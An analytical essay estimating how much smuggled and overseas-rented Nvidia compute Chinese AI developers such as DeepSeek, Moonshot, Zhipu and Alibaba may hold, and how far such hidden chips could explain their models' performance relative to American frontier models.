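DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, met investors in May 2026, and a transcript leaked in July. In it, Liang says DeepSeek has compute equal to about 20,000 "H" chips, roughly a tenth of what the leading American developers have. Digital Citizen's *DeepSeek CEO Says Huawei's AI Hardware Can Replace NVIDIA Racks* interprets "H" as the H100 and reports that DeepSeek had added much of this compute in the previous two months.

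The transcript is probably genuine, but its numbers may not be exact. The Chinese business site 虎嗅网 published it as *来自微信群的“梁文锋谈话实录”（全文）* (2026), warning that software had produced the text from a recording and that DeepSeek had not confirmed it. One of the site's own summaries gives the 20,000 as the total for all of China. *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？* (李 and 温, 2026) reports that an investor in DeepSeek vouched for the content, though DeepSeek did not answer 李 and 温's questions. Within days DeepSeek suspended its next fundraising round, according to *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026).

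Liang's figure is hard to reconcile with the SemiAnalysis estimate of 27,700 H100e more than a year earlier. Leaving out the H20s and A100s would reduce that estimate to exactly 20,000, but then DeepSeek could not have added much of its compute in spring 2026. Either SemiAnalysis overestimated, or Liang left out chips that High-Flyer uses for trading.

Liang also said that Huawei had allotted DeepSeek about 16,000 Ascend 950s, which Liang considered equal to 4,000 Nvidia Blackwells, or about 10,000 H100e. The two V4 models started on different kinds of Blackwell, so DeepSeek probably used two clusters, with a combined 7,500 to 10,000 H100e. Together with the Huawei chips, these account for nearly all of the 20,000 and leave no room for the H800s DeepSeek says it has. Liang's total therefore probably excludes some chips, perhaps because the Huawei chips had not arrived yet or because Liang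 left out rented clusters.

DeepSeek released V4 with software tuned for Huawei's Ascend chips, and Reuters reported that some of the training had used them. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026), an engineering analysis, estimates that 16,000 Ascends could serve DeepSeek's current users and do much of its post-training, the later stage in which a developer refines a model with examples and practice problems. Cunningham finds no proof that DeepSeek used them for pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from trillions of tokens. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed*, a survey of 4,000 popular models in May 2026, found that DeepSeek had not disclosed any training on Ascends.

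Liang's ratio of four Ascends to one Blackwell is reasonable for serving users, but Cunningham estimates that large training runs need eight to ten Ascends per Blackwell. At that ratio, 16,000 Ascends would equal 1,600 to 2,000 Blackwells, not far below the estimate for V4-Pro. Cunningham thinks DeepSeek still does its main training runs on Nvidia hardware. If so, the reason may be software and reliability as much as the number of Huawei chips available. The Huawei chips still help indirectly, because using them to serve users frees Nvidia chips for training.

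DeepSeek can't count on Huawei chips for much larger training runs soon. Liang told investors that a model on the scale of today's largest would need about 50,000 GB300s or 200,000 Ascend 950s. China makes only small quantities of the fast memory that AI chips need, and Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei had to rely on Chinese-made memory, its compute output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

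### Moonshot, Zhipu and Alibaba

In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, alleged that Moonshot, the Beijing developer of the Kimi models, had acquired servers with Nvidia GB300s and had used other GB300s in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". Neither Moonshot nor Nvidia responded to requests for comment, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026).

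Kratsios made the claim under his own name but published no evidence. The analysis of Kimi K3's weights later supported part of it, because the weights matched a GB200 or GB300. The analysis could not show whether Moonshot owned the chips, which matters a great deal legally because a Chinese company needed a licence to buy GB300s anywhere, while renting them in Thailand was generally lawful at the time.

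Moonshot seems to have wanted to rent chips. It dropped a $150 million deal to use Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data center after the November 2026 rule on remote access, according to The Information's *China's Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. At the price per chip that Tencent reportedly paid in Japan, $150 million would rent about 1,900 B200s, close to the low end of the estimate for Kimi K3's cluster.

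Moonshot usually goes about six months between major releases. It expects that gap to grow to a year or longer if it loses all its overseas compute, according to people familiar with the matter cited in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters story in The Business Times. If the gap depended only on compute, one at least twice as long would mean that at least half of the compute Moonshot uses to develop models is abroad. Releases also depend on staff, data and ideas, so this is a rough estimate, but it suggests that Moonshot's overseas share is large.

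Zhipu, also known as Z.AI, had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November. One person told Reuters that American companies' measures against distillation had already delayed it and that the new rule could push it back to early 2027 or later. Zhipu therefore seems to depend on overseas chips too, although it was the only notable developer in the Hugging Face survey to document training on Huawei chips. The newest Zhipu models that Unemployment Labs could read matched Nvidia's Hopper chips.

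Alibaba's result also pointed to Hopper chips. Hopper includes the H800, which Alibaba could buy lawfully until October 2023, and the H100 and H200. The method can't distinguish them, so the chips could have been lawfully bought, smuggled or rented. The best evidence on Alibaba still concerns rental. According to The Business Times, the New York Times reported that Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian unit, ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data center in Johor. Together with Apex's reported prepayment, this identifies a customer, a supplier and a site, but not the number of chips or any particular model.

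### Complaints about shortage

Chinese developers often say they are short of compute. Liang said in July 2024 that DeepSeek's problem was bans on advanced chips and had never been money. A writer for Understanding AI spent ten days visiting Chinese AI companies, including Moonshot, and came away convinced that compute shortages were holding them back.

These statements are good evidence that the companies depend on chips abroad, since a company with plenty of chips at home would have no reason to expect a six-month delay from losing overseas ones. But the statements also serve the companies' interests. Claiming a shortage gives a company an excuse to offer investors for a late model and makes a finished one look more efficient. It can also help persuade Beijing to release the H200s in Hong Kong or Washington to grant a licence, and it draws attention away from any smuggled chips the company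 may have.

The person who said that anti-distillation measures had delayed GLM-5.5 implied that Zhipu had been relying on answers from its rivals' models, and the statement is more convincing because it could hurt the speaker. Anthropic disclosed in September that it had intercepted nearly 200 million exchanges that it linked to suspected distillation involving Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu, according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026). DeepSeek's researchers estimated internally that losing access to distillation could put them nine months behind the American leaders instead of three to six. These companies therefore face limits on both compute and distillation, so we can't tell from a late release how much of the delay comes from compute.

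DeepSeek temporarily stopped accepting new users in early 2025, when it was attracting more attention than ever. It blamed cyberattacks, but CSIS considers a lack of chips far more likely. Turning away users is better evidence of a shortage than saying there is one, because few companies would give up customers just to support such a claim.

### Turning hidden chips into a training cluster

A developer that owns thousands of smuggled chips may still be unable to train a large model on them. In a large training run, each chip processes part of the data, and the chips must combine their results before any of them can continue, so the slowest chip limits the speed of the whole run.

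Small mixed lots therefore provide less usable computing power than their total in H100e. If a developer combines 1,000 H100s with 1,000 B200s and gives each chip the same amount of work, the B200s spend 60% of their time waiting for the H100s. The cluster performs like 2,000 H100s, though its chips add up to 3,500 H100e. Engineers can recover some of the loss by giving the B200s more work. Combining chips from different makers is much harder, because they use different software, connections and number formats.

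Training also depends on the connections between servers. Many recent models divide their parameters into groups called experts and send each token to only a few of them, which may be on different machines. Smuggled servers have fast links between their own eight chips, but the buyer still needs network equipment to join hundreds of servers.

Lack of support from Nvidia matters most in large clusters. A cluster of 2,500 chips has about 310 eight-chip servers. If each server broke down once a year, the cluster would have a breakdown on most days, and any breakdown could stop the training run until engineers replaced the server and restarted from the last saved copy of the model. But a buyer can keep spare servers, and a 10% reserve for this cluster would cost about $15 million at the black-market price the Financial Times reported.

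Price is not much of an obstacle for the best-funded developers. At about $60,000 each, 2,500 B200s would cost about $150 million, while Moonshot's latest funding round raised $3.5 billion. Renting is cheaper for a single run. A B300 cost $7.19 an hour in late November 2026, according to an index cited by The Business Times, so renting 2,500 of them for 75 days would cost about $32 million.

Smuggled chips can also be useful without working as one cluster. Cunningham estimates that the final pre-training run may account for a fifth or less of all the compute used to develop a model. Small experiments, tests and the generation of training data can run on separate groups of servers. Most reinforcement learning, which trains a model on its own attempts at problems, can too, because most of the time is spent generating those attempts. Scattered smuggled chips are poorly suited to the final run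 but can be used for much of the rest. One vendor told The New York Times of a delivery with more than 2,000 chips, so a single large scheme could also supply a cluster for the final run.

### Distance and data

Rented clusters avoid most of these problems because the provider buys matching servers and can get them repaired. ChinaTalk is doubtful about large-scale training on them because of latency, the time a signal takes to travel. A commenter on the article disagreed and thought China's rules on exporting user data were a bigger barrier.

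Shanghai is about 3,800 kilometres from Johor, so a signal in optical fibre needs at least 38 milliseconds for a round trip, or perhaps 80 over real networks. In a chat, this delays the start of every answer. The delay adds up when an AI agent has to consult a database in China repeatedly. At 80 milliseconds each, 100 requests in a row would add eight seconds.

A training run is much less sensitive to distance. In the first section's example, ten thousand H100s could process 10 million tokens in about 1.5 seconds and would repeat this step a million times. The chips may exchange data a hundred times or more within each step, but all of that data stays in the building. Engineers in Shanghai only start the run and monitor it, so a delay of 80 milliseconds makes no difference.

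Splitting one training run between Shanghai and Johor would make it much slower because of the distance. A hundred exchanges at 80 milliseconds each would add eight seconds to every 1.5-second step, so the 17-day run would take about three and a half months, even with unlimited bandwidth. A developer therefore can't combine a rented overseas cluster and its chips in China into one larger cluster, but it can use each for a different model or experiment.

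China's data rules are a minor obstacle, because they mainly affect the later, smaller stage of training that uses Chinese users' conversations. Since November 2026, the more serious limit has been the American licence threshold of about 330 B200s. A cluster of that size would need about a year and a half for Kimi K3's final training run, based on the middle of the estimates for that model.

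## How much overperformance hidden compute could explain

Extra compute lets a developer reach a given level of performance sooner. The effect of hidden chips can therefore be expressed in months of progress and compared with the measured lag between Chinese and American models.

### Converting compute into months

If hidden chips multiply a developer's compute by m, and compute at the frontier grows g-fold a year, the hidden chips are worth ln(m) ÷ ln(g) years of progress, where ln is the natural logarithm. This is how long frontier compute takes to grow by a factor of m. If compute grows fivefold a year, a developer with five times as much compute as outsiders think is one year further along than they think, and a developer with 25 times as much is two years further along.

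For China as a whole, ChinaTalk's medians for smuggled and rented chips give a middle value of 2.1 for m. Combining the ends of Epoch AI's interval for smuggling with the ends of ChinaTalk's interval for rental gives a low value of 1.65 and a high value of 3.5.

| National case | m | Months gained from growth in compute alone (g = 5) | Months gained with better methods included (g = 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
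| Low | 1.65 | 3.7 | 2.2 |
| Middle | 2.1 | 5.5 | 3.3 |
| High | 3.5 | 9.3 | 5.6 |

Fivefold growth is a round figure, a little above McGuire's estimate of 4.2-fold for leading training runs. Using his estimate would raise the middle result from 5.5 months to 6.2. The last column also assumes that better methods cut the compute needed for a given result to a third each year. A year of progress then equals a 15-fold increase in compute (5 × 3), so doubling a developer's compute equals fewer months of progress.

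Which column applies depends on how methods spread. If Chinese developers can get the latest methods because rivals publish them or staff bring them when they change jobs, hidden chips add only compute, and g = 15 is right. If a developer has to discover methods through its own experiments, more chips also bring better methods, and g = 5 is closer. Chinese developers share a lot of research openly, but the American leaders now publish little about their best models, so the true value probably lies between the two columns.

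Neither growth rate is certain. Since m compares whole stocks of chips, growth in a developer's total compute may be a better guide than growth in the largest training runs. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute spending is only tripling each year. At that rate, the middle case is worth 8.1 months, or 4.1 with better methods. However, Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index of model ability grew almost twice as fast over two recent years as over the two before. If better methods caused the acceleration, hidden chips are worth fewer months than the table shows.

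### The measured gap between Chinese and American models

That index, the Epoch Capabilities Index, combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests) into one score. According to Epoch AI, the best Chinese models have trailed the best American ones on it by an average of seven months since 2023, ranging from four to 14 months. The lag is the time since the top American score was last no higher than the current top Chinese score, counting scores within one point as equal.

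The best Chinese score in the data of September 1, 2026 is 157.3, for Moonshot's Kimi K3, released on July 16. That is between the scores of two OpenAI models, GPT-5.3 Codex (156.2, released on February 5) and GPT-5.4 Pro (158.6, released on March 5), so Kimi K3 was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind at release. But the 90% interval for its score runs from 154.7 to 159.7. On Epoch AI's trend line for the leading models, which rises by 14 points a year, that range corresponds to a lag of three to seven months. The uncertainty in a single model's score is about as large as the effect of hidden compute in the middle case.

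CAISI (2026), the US government's center for testing AI models, found a larger gap for DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April. It put the model about eight months behind, level with GPT-5. Epoch AI's index also scores the two similarly, with V4 Pro at 149.2 and GPT-5 at 150.0. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro looked only about two months behind.

In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) judged that Zhipu's model, released in June, was similar overall to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December, a gap of about six months. The evaluator METR had earlier found a gap in the same range, with DeepSeek's mid-2025 models about as good at working autonomously as leading models from late 2024.

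By other measures, the gap appears to have almost closed. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of front-end coding (the parts of websites that users see). In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 calculated that Kimi K3 was only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. But that index gives 58% of its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems, and scaling01 considers Epoch AI's index a better measure of general ability.

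| Chinese model | Measure | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | CAISI's tests | About 8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | DeepSeek's reported results | About 2 |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | CAISI's tests | About 6 |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Epoch AI's index | 4.4–5.3 |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Artificial Analysis index | 1.2–1.6 |

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) also concluded that the gap between the top American and Chinese models had "closed almost completely". The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) puts the remaining gap at 2.7%. A small difference in scores can still mean a lag of many months, because most leading models now do well on older tests. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, V4 Pro scored 90% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On PortBench, a software test that CAISI has not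 published, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

The broader tests suggest Chinese models released in mid-2026 were about five to eight months behind. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi estimates that model was at least four months behind, and probably six. Comparing release dates may understate the gap. Anthropic's staff could use Mythos Preview from February 24, 2026, six weeks before the company announced it, and scaling01 thinks longer safety testing in the United States could add another month.

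The gap may also have grown since. In late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) put the possible lag at up to nine months as export controls and measures against distillation tighten.

### From the gap to the overperformance

A developer's apparent overperformance, in months, is its predicted gap minus its measured gap. The same formula gives the predicted gap when m is the ratio of an American leader's compute to the Chinese developer's. If both use equally good methods, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute should be about 10 months behind at g = 15, or 17 months at g = 5.

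DeepSeek is the only Chinese developer with a public compute figure good enough for this calculation. In the leaked transcript from May 2026, Liang put its compute at about 20,000 H100e. OpenAI had roughly 870,000 H100e for research and training at the end of 2025, about 44 times as much. At g = 15, DeepSeek should therefore have been about 17 months behind. CAISI measured a lag of eight months for V4 Pro, about nine months less than expected from DeepSeek's compute.

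Hidden compute would explain all nine months of overperformance only if DeepSeek had about seven times its stated compute. If hidden chips only doubled its compute, as in the middle national case, they would explain 3.3 months, or a little over a third. At g = 5, the predicted gap is 28 months and the overperformance is 20 months. The same hidden chips would then explain 5.5 months, or about a quarter of the overperformance.

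These shares depend heavily on the comparison with OpenAI. Liang described DeepSeek's compute as a tenth of what the American leaders have. If that ratio is right, the overperformance at g = 15 is only about two months, and multiplying DeepSeek's compute by 1.6 would explain it. Liang's figure of 20,000 may already include some smuggled or rented chips, in which case the overperformance relative to DeepSeek's visible chips is larger than these figures.

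The calculation also assumes that DeepSeek and OpenAI spend compute in the same way. OpenAI's total covers video models, abandoned projects and research on products that DeepSeek doesn't make. A company that concentrates on a few language models can put a much larger share of its chips into each one. This difference in allocation may explain part of the apparent overperformance.

### Why a national average says little about one company

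A company without access to hidden chips has an m of 1, no matter how many chips other Chinese companies have smuggled or rented. A single large lease can raise a company's m far above the national average.

ByteDance plans to rent 36,000 B200s in Malaysia, equivalent to 90,000 H100s. In 60 days, the cluster would supply about 130 million H100e-hours (90,000 × 60 × 24). This is about 46 times the 2.788 million H800-hours that DeepSeek disclosed for training V3, and more than 40% of the 298 million H100e-hours that ChinaTalk allows for all AI training in China in a year.

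A developer with 10,000 H100e of known chips would have ten times as much compute if it rented that cluster. The increase would equal 10 months of progress at g = 15 and 17 months at g = 5, several times the gain in the middle national case. One lease can explain a very large overperformance, but only in models that the developer trained after the cluster was running.

### Which chips arrived in time

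Much of the hidden stock became available too late to explain the performance of older models. DeepSeek released V3 on December 26, 2024. If DeepSeek trained it on 2,048 H800s, as reported in its technical paper, the disclosed GPU-hours amount to 57 days of training, which must have begun by the end of October.

Based on Epoch AI's quarterly weights, about 108,000 H100e of smuggled chips had reached China by the end of September 2024, about a sixth of the total at the end of 2025. The overseas leases with known chip counts were all reported in 2025 and 2026. Applying an m of 2.1 to a 2024 model would therefore be a serious mistake.

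Nearly all of the smuggled chips in the estimate had arrived in time to train models released in 2026. The weights of DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K3 also match Blackwells, which Chinese companies could not lawfully import.

If the surge in hidden chips during 2025 had been the main cause of Chinese progress, the gap should have narrowed afterwards. Epoch AI's scores show this only faintly:

| Model | Released | Months behind on release |
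|---|---|---|
| Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-Thinking | July 2025 | 3.3–3.8 |
| Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 6.7–7.2 |
| Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 5.0–6.4 |
| Moonshot's Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 4.4–5.3 |

Moonshot caught up by about two months between November 2025 and July 2026, roughly the gain in the low national case. But Alibaba's model had been even closer in July 2025, when many of that year's smuggled chips had yet to arrive. Hidden chips could still have had an effect even if the gap held steady, because American developers were adding compute very quickly and Chinese developers may have needed the extra chips just to keep pace.

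### Whether DeepSeek-V3's final run needed hidden chips

DeepSeek-V3 made many people suspect hidden chips, because DeepSeek reported so little compute for such a good model. V3 scored 133.1 on Epoch AI's index, three points above Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet from six months earlier. Epoch AI estimates that training the Claude model took eight times as much compute as V3, though it labels this estimate speculative.

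DeepSeek published enough about V3 for outsiders to check whether the disclosed GPU hours were sufficient. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, the training took 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Epoch AI's figure is 3.4 × 10²⁴.

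DeepSeek's final training run did not need hidden chips. The disclosed 2.788 million H800 hours are about 10 billion seconds, so each chip had to perform about 3.3 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. That is a third of the H800's peak speed at 16-bit precision, and well-run training often reaches 40%. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic at 8-bit precision, where the peak is twice as high, so the chips needed to reach only about a sixth of that peak.

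This shows that DeepSeek's account is possible but doesn't prove it. Anyone can confirm the model's size from the published weights, but only DeepSeek knows how many tokens it used and which chips it trained on. However, even with ChinaTalk's 50% allowance for underreporting, the run would take only 17 days on 10,000 H800s, the number SemiAnalysis thinks DeepSeek and its parent had.

Other developers have since trained models with similar amounts of compute. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, took about 4.9 × 10²⁴ operations by Epoch AI's estimate and scored 140.7. DeepSeek's R1, released seven months earlier, took 4.0 × 10²⁴ and scored 139.7. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI had stronger models of its own to learn from. Still, it is hard to argue that compute figures like DeepSeek's must be false when one of the richest companies in AI chose to train a model on about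 as much.

### What the disclosed hours leave out

The DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report states that the 2.788 million GPU hours exclude earlier research and experiments. DeepSeek could have used hidden chips for that work, or to generate training data, without affecting the figure for the final run.

The undisclosed compute could be several times what DeepSeek disclosed. If the final run was a fifth of the total, the highest share Cunningham estimates, V3 would have taken about 14 million GPU-hours. Ten thousand H800s could supply that in 58 days, and 2,048 could in a little over nine months. If the final run was a tenth of the total, 10,000 H800s would need nearly four months. DeepSeek could therefore have done this work on chips it reportedly bought lawfully, but it would have had fewer left for other projects and for serving users.

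Hidden compute spent on experiments would be particularly hard to recognize. Experiments lead to better designs, which reduce the compute needed for the final run. An outsider would see an unusually efficient developer, because the disclosed run really would be efficient. Compute and methods are therefore less distinct than they appear in the two columns of the first table.

ChinaTalk's estimate of training compute adds only about 50 million H100e-hours a year for research and experiments across China, equivalent to about 5,700 H100s running all year. DeepSeek, Alibaba, ByteDance, Moonshot and Zhipu could easily use more than that between them. An estimate built from finished models will tend to miss hidden chips if developers use them mainly for research.

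### Models trained on Blackwells

Kimi K3 shows how the apparent overperformance changes when outsiders can estimate the number of hidden chips used in the final run. The middle estimate, based on the model's weights, is a cluster of about 6,250 H100e. That cluster would supply about 11 million H100e-hours over 75 days, four times V3's disclosed total. At 40% of peak 16-bit speed, this comes to about 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations.

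This is a small total for such a capable model. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released in 2023, took 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, and its speculative estimate for GPT-5 is 6.6 × 10²⁵. Kimi K3 scores seven points higher than GPT-5, a gap equal to half a year of progress at the frontier. Even a cluster of 8,000 Blackwells, the top of the range, would bring Kimi K3's total to only about 5 × 10²⁵. Moonshot probably could not have trained the model in this way without hidden chips, but the number of chips in the final run does not explain the model's performance.

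The explanation must therefore be experiments and other work outside that run, better methods, or training on other models' answers. Training at 8-bit precision could have doubled the number of operations, but that would still leave Kimi K3 at about half of GPT-5's estimated total. Part of Kimi K3's score also comes from compute used after training. The blogger thezvi notes that Moonshot tested it at maximum effort, and that it typically used many more tokens than Fable or Sol do in similar tests.

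Better methods can improve a model much more than the small amount of extra compute they use would suggest. DeepSeek built R1 by training V3 on reasoning problems, and R1 scored almost seven points higher than V3 for about 18% more training compute. Another likely cause of overperformance is training on rivals' outputs. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that federal agencies accused six Chinese companies of doing this with American models.

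### What this means for claims of theft

If hidden compute could explain why a Chinese model performs better than its developer's known chips would suggest, that performance is weak evidence that the developer stole American technology. Some people argue that the developer of such a model must have stolen the technology, but their argument is only as reliable as the count of the developer's chips.

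Overperformance is weaker evidence of theft when honest developers often overperform too, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 30% chance that a developer stole technology, and expects 90% of developers who stole it to overperform. If only 30% of honest developers would overperform, seeing this developer overperform raises the chance of theft to 56%. If hidden chips and good methods would make 70% of honest developers overperform, the chance rises only to 36%.

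Hidden compute does not rule out theft, because a developer can use smuggled or rented chips and also steal code or training methods, which are more valuable to a company with enough chips to use them. Proof of smuggling would not establish that a company had copied a model, though it would show that the company was willing to obtain American technology illegally.

A model's pattern of strengths is somewhat more informative about hidden compute than its overall score. More training compute tends to improve a model across many kinds of task, while training on a rival's answers helps most with the kinds of questions the developer asked. Kimi K3 did very well at web design but much worse at hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by the British and American governments, found that it never ran arbitrary code in 41 attempts to exploit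 software flaws, while the most capable models succeeded in 20 on average.

Such unevenness is consistent with distillation, and thezvi considers Kimi K3 "somewhat distilled". But it could also arise because the developer concentrated on the skills its customers pay for or trained for popular benchmarks. It is even weaker evidence of theft of code or weights, since a copied model should share the original's weaknesses as well as its strengths.

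Direct evidence is much better for any of these claims. Account records can show who collected a rival model's answers and how many they collected. Anthropic says its records showed this for nearly 200 million exchanges. Access logs can show that someone copied files, and close similarities between two sets of weights can reveal a copied model. None of this evidence requires knowing how many chips the developer had.
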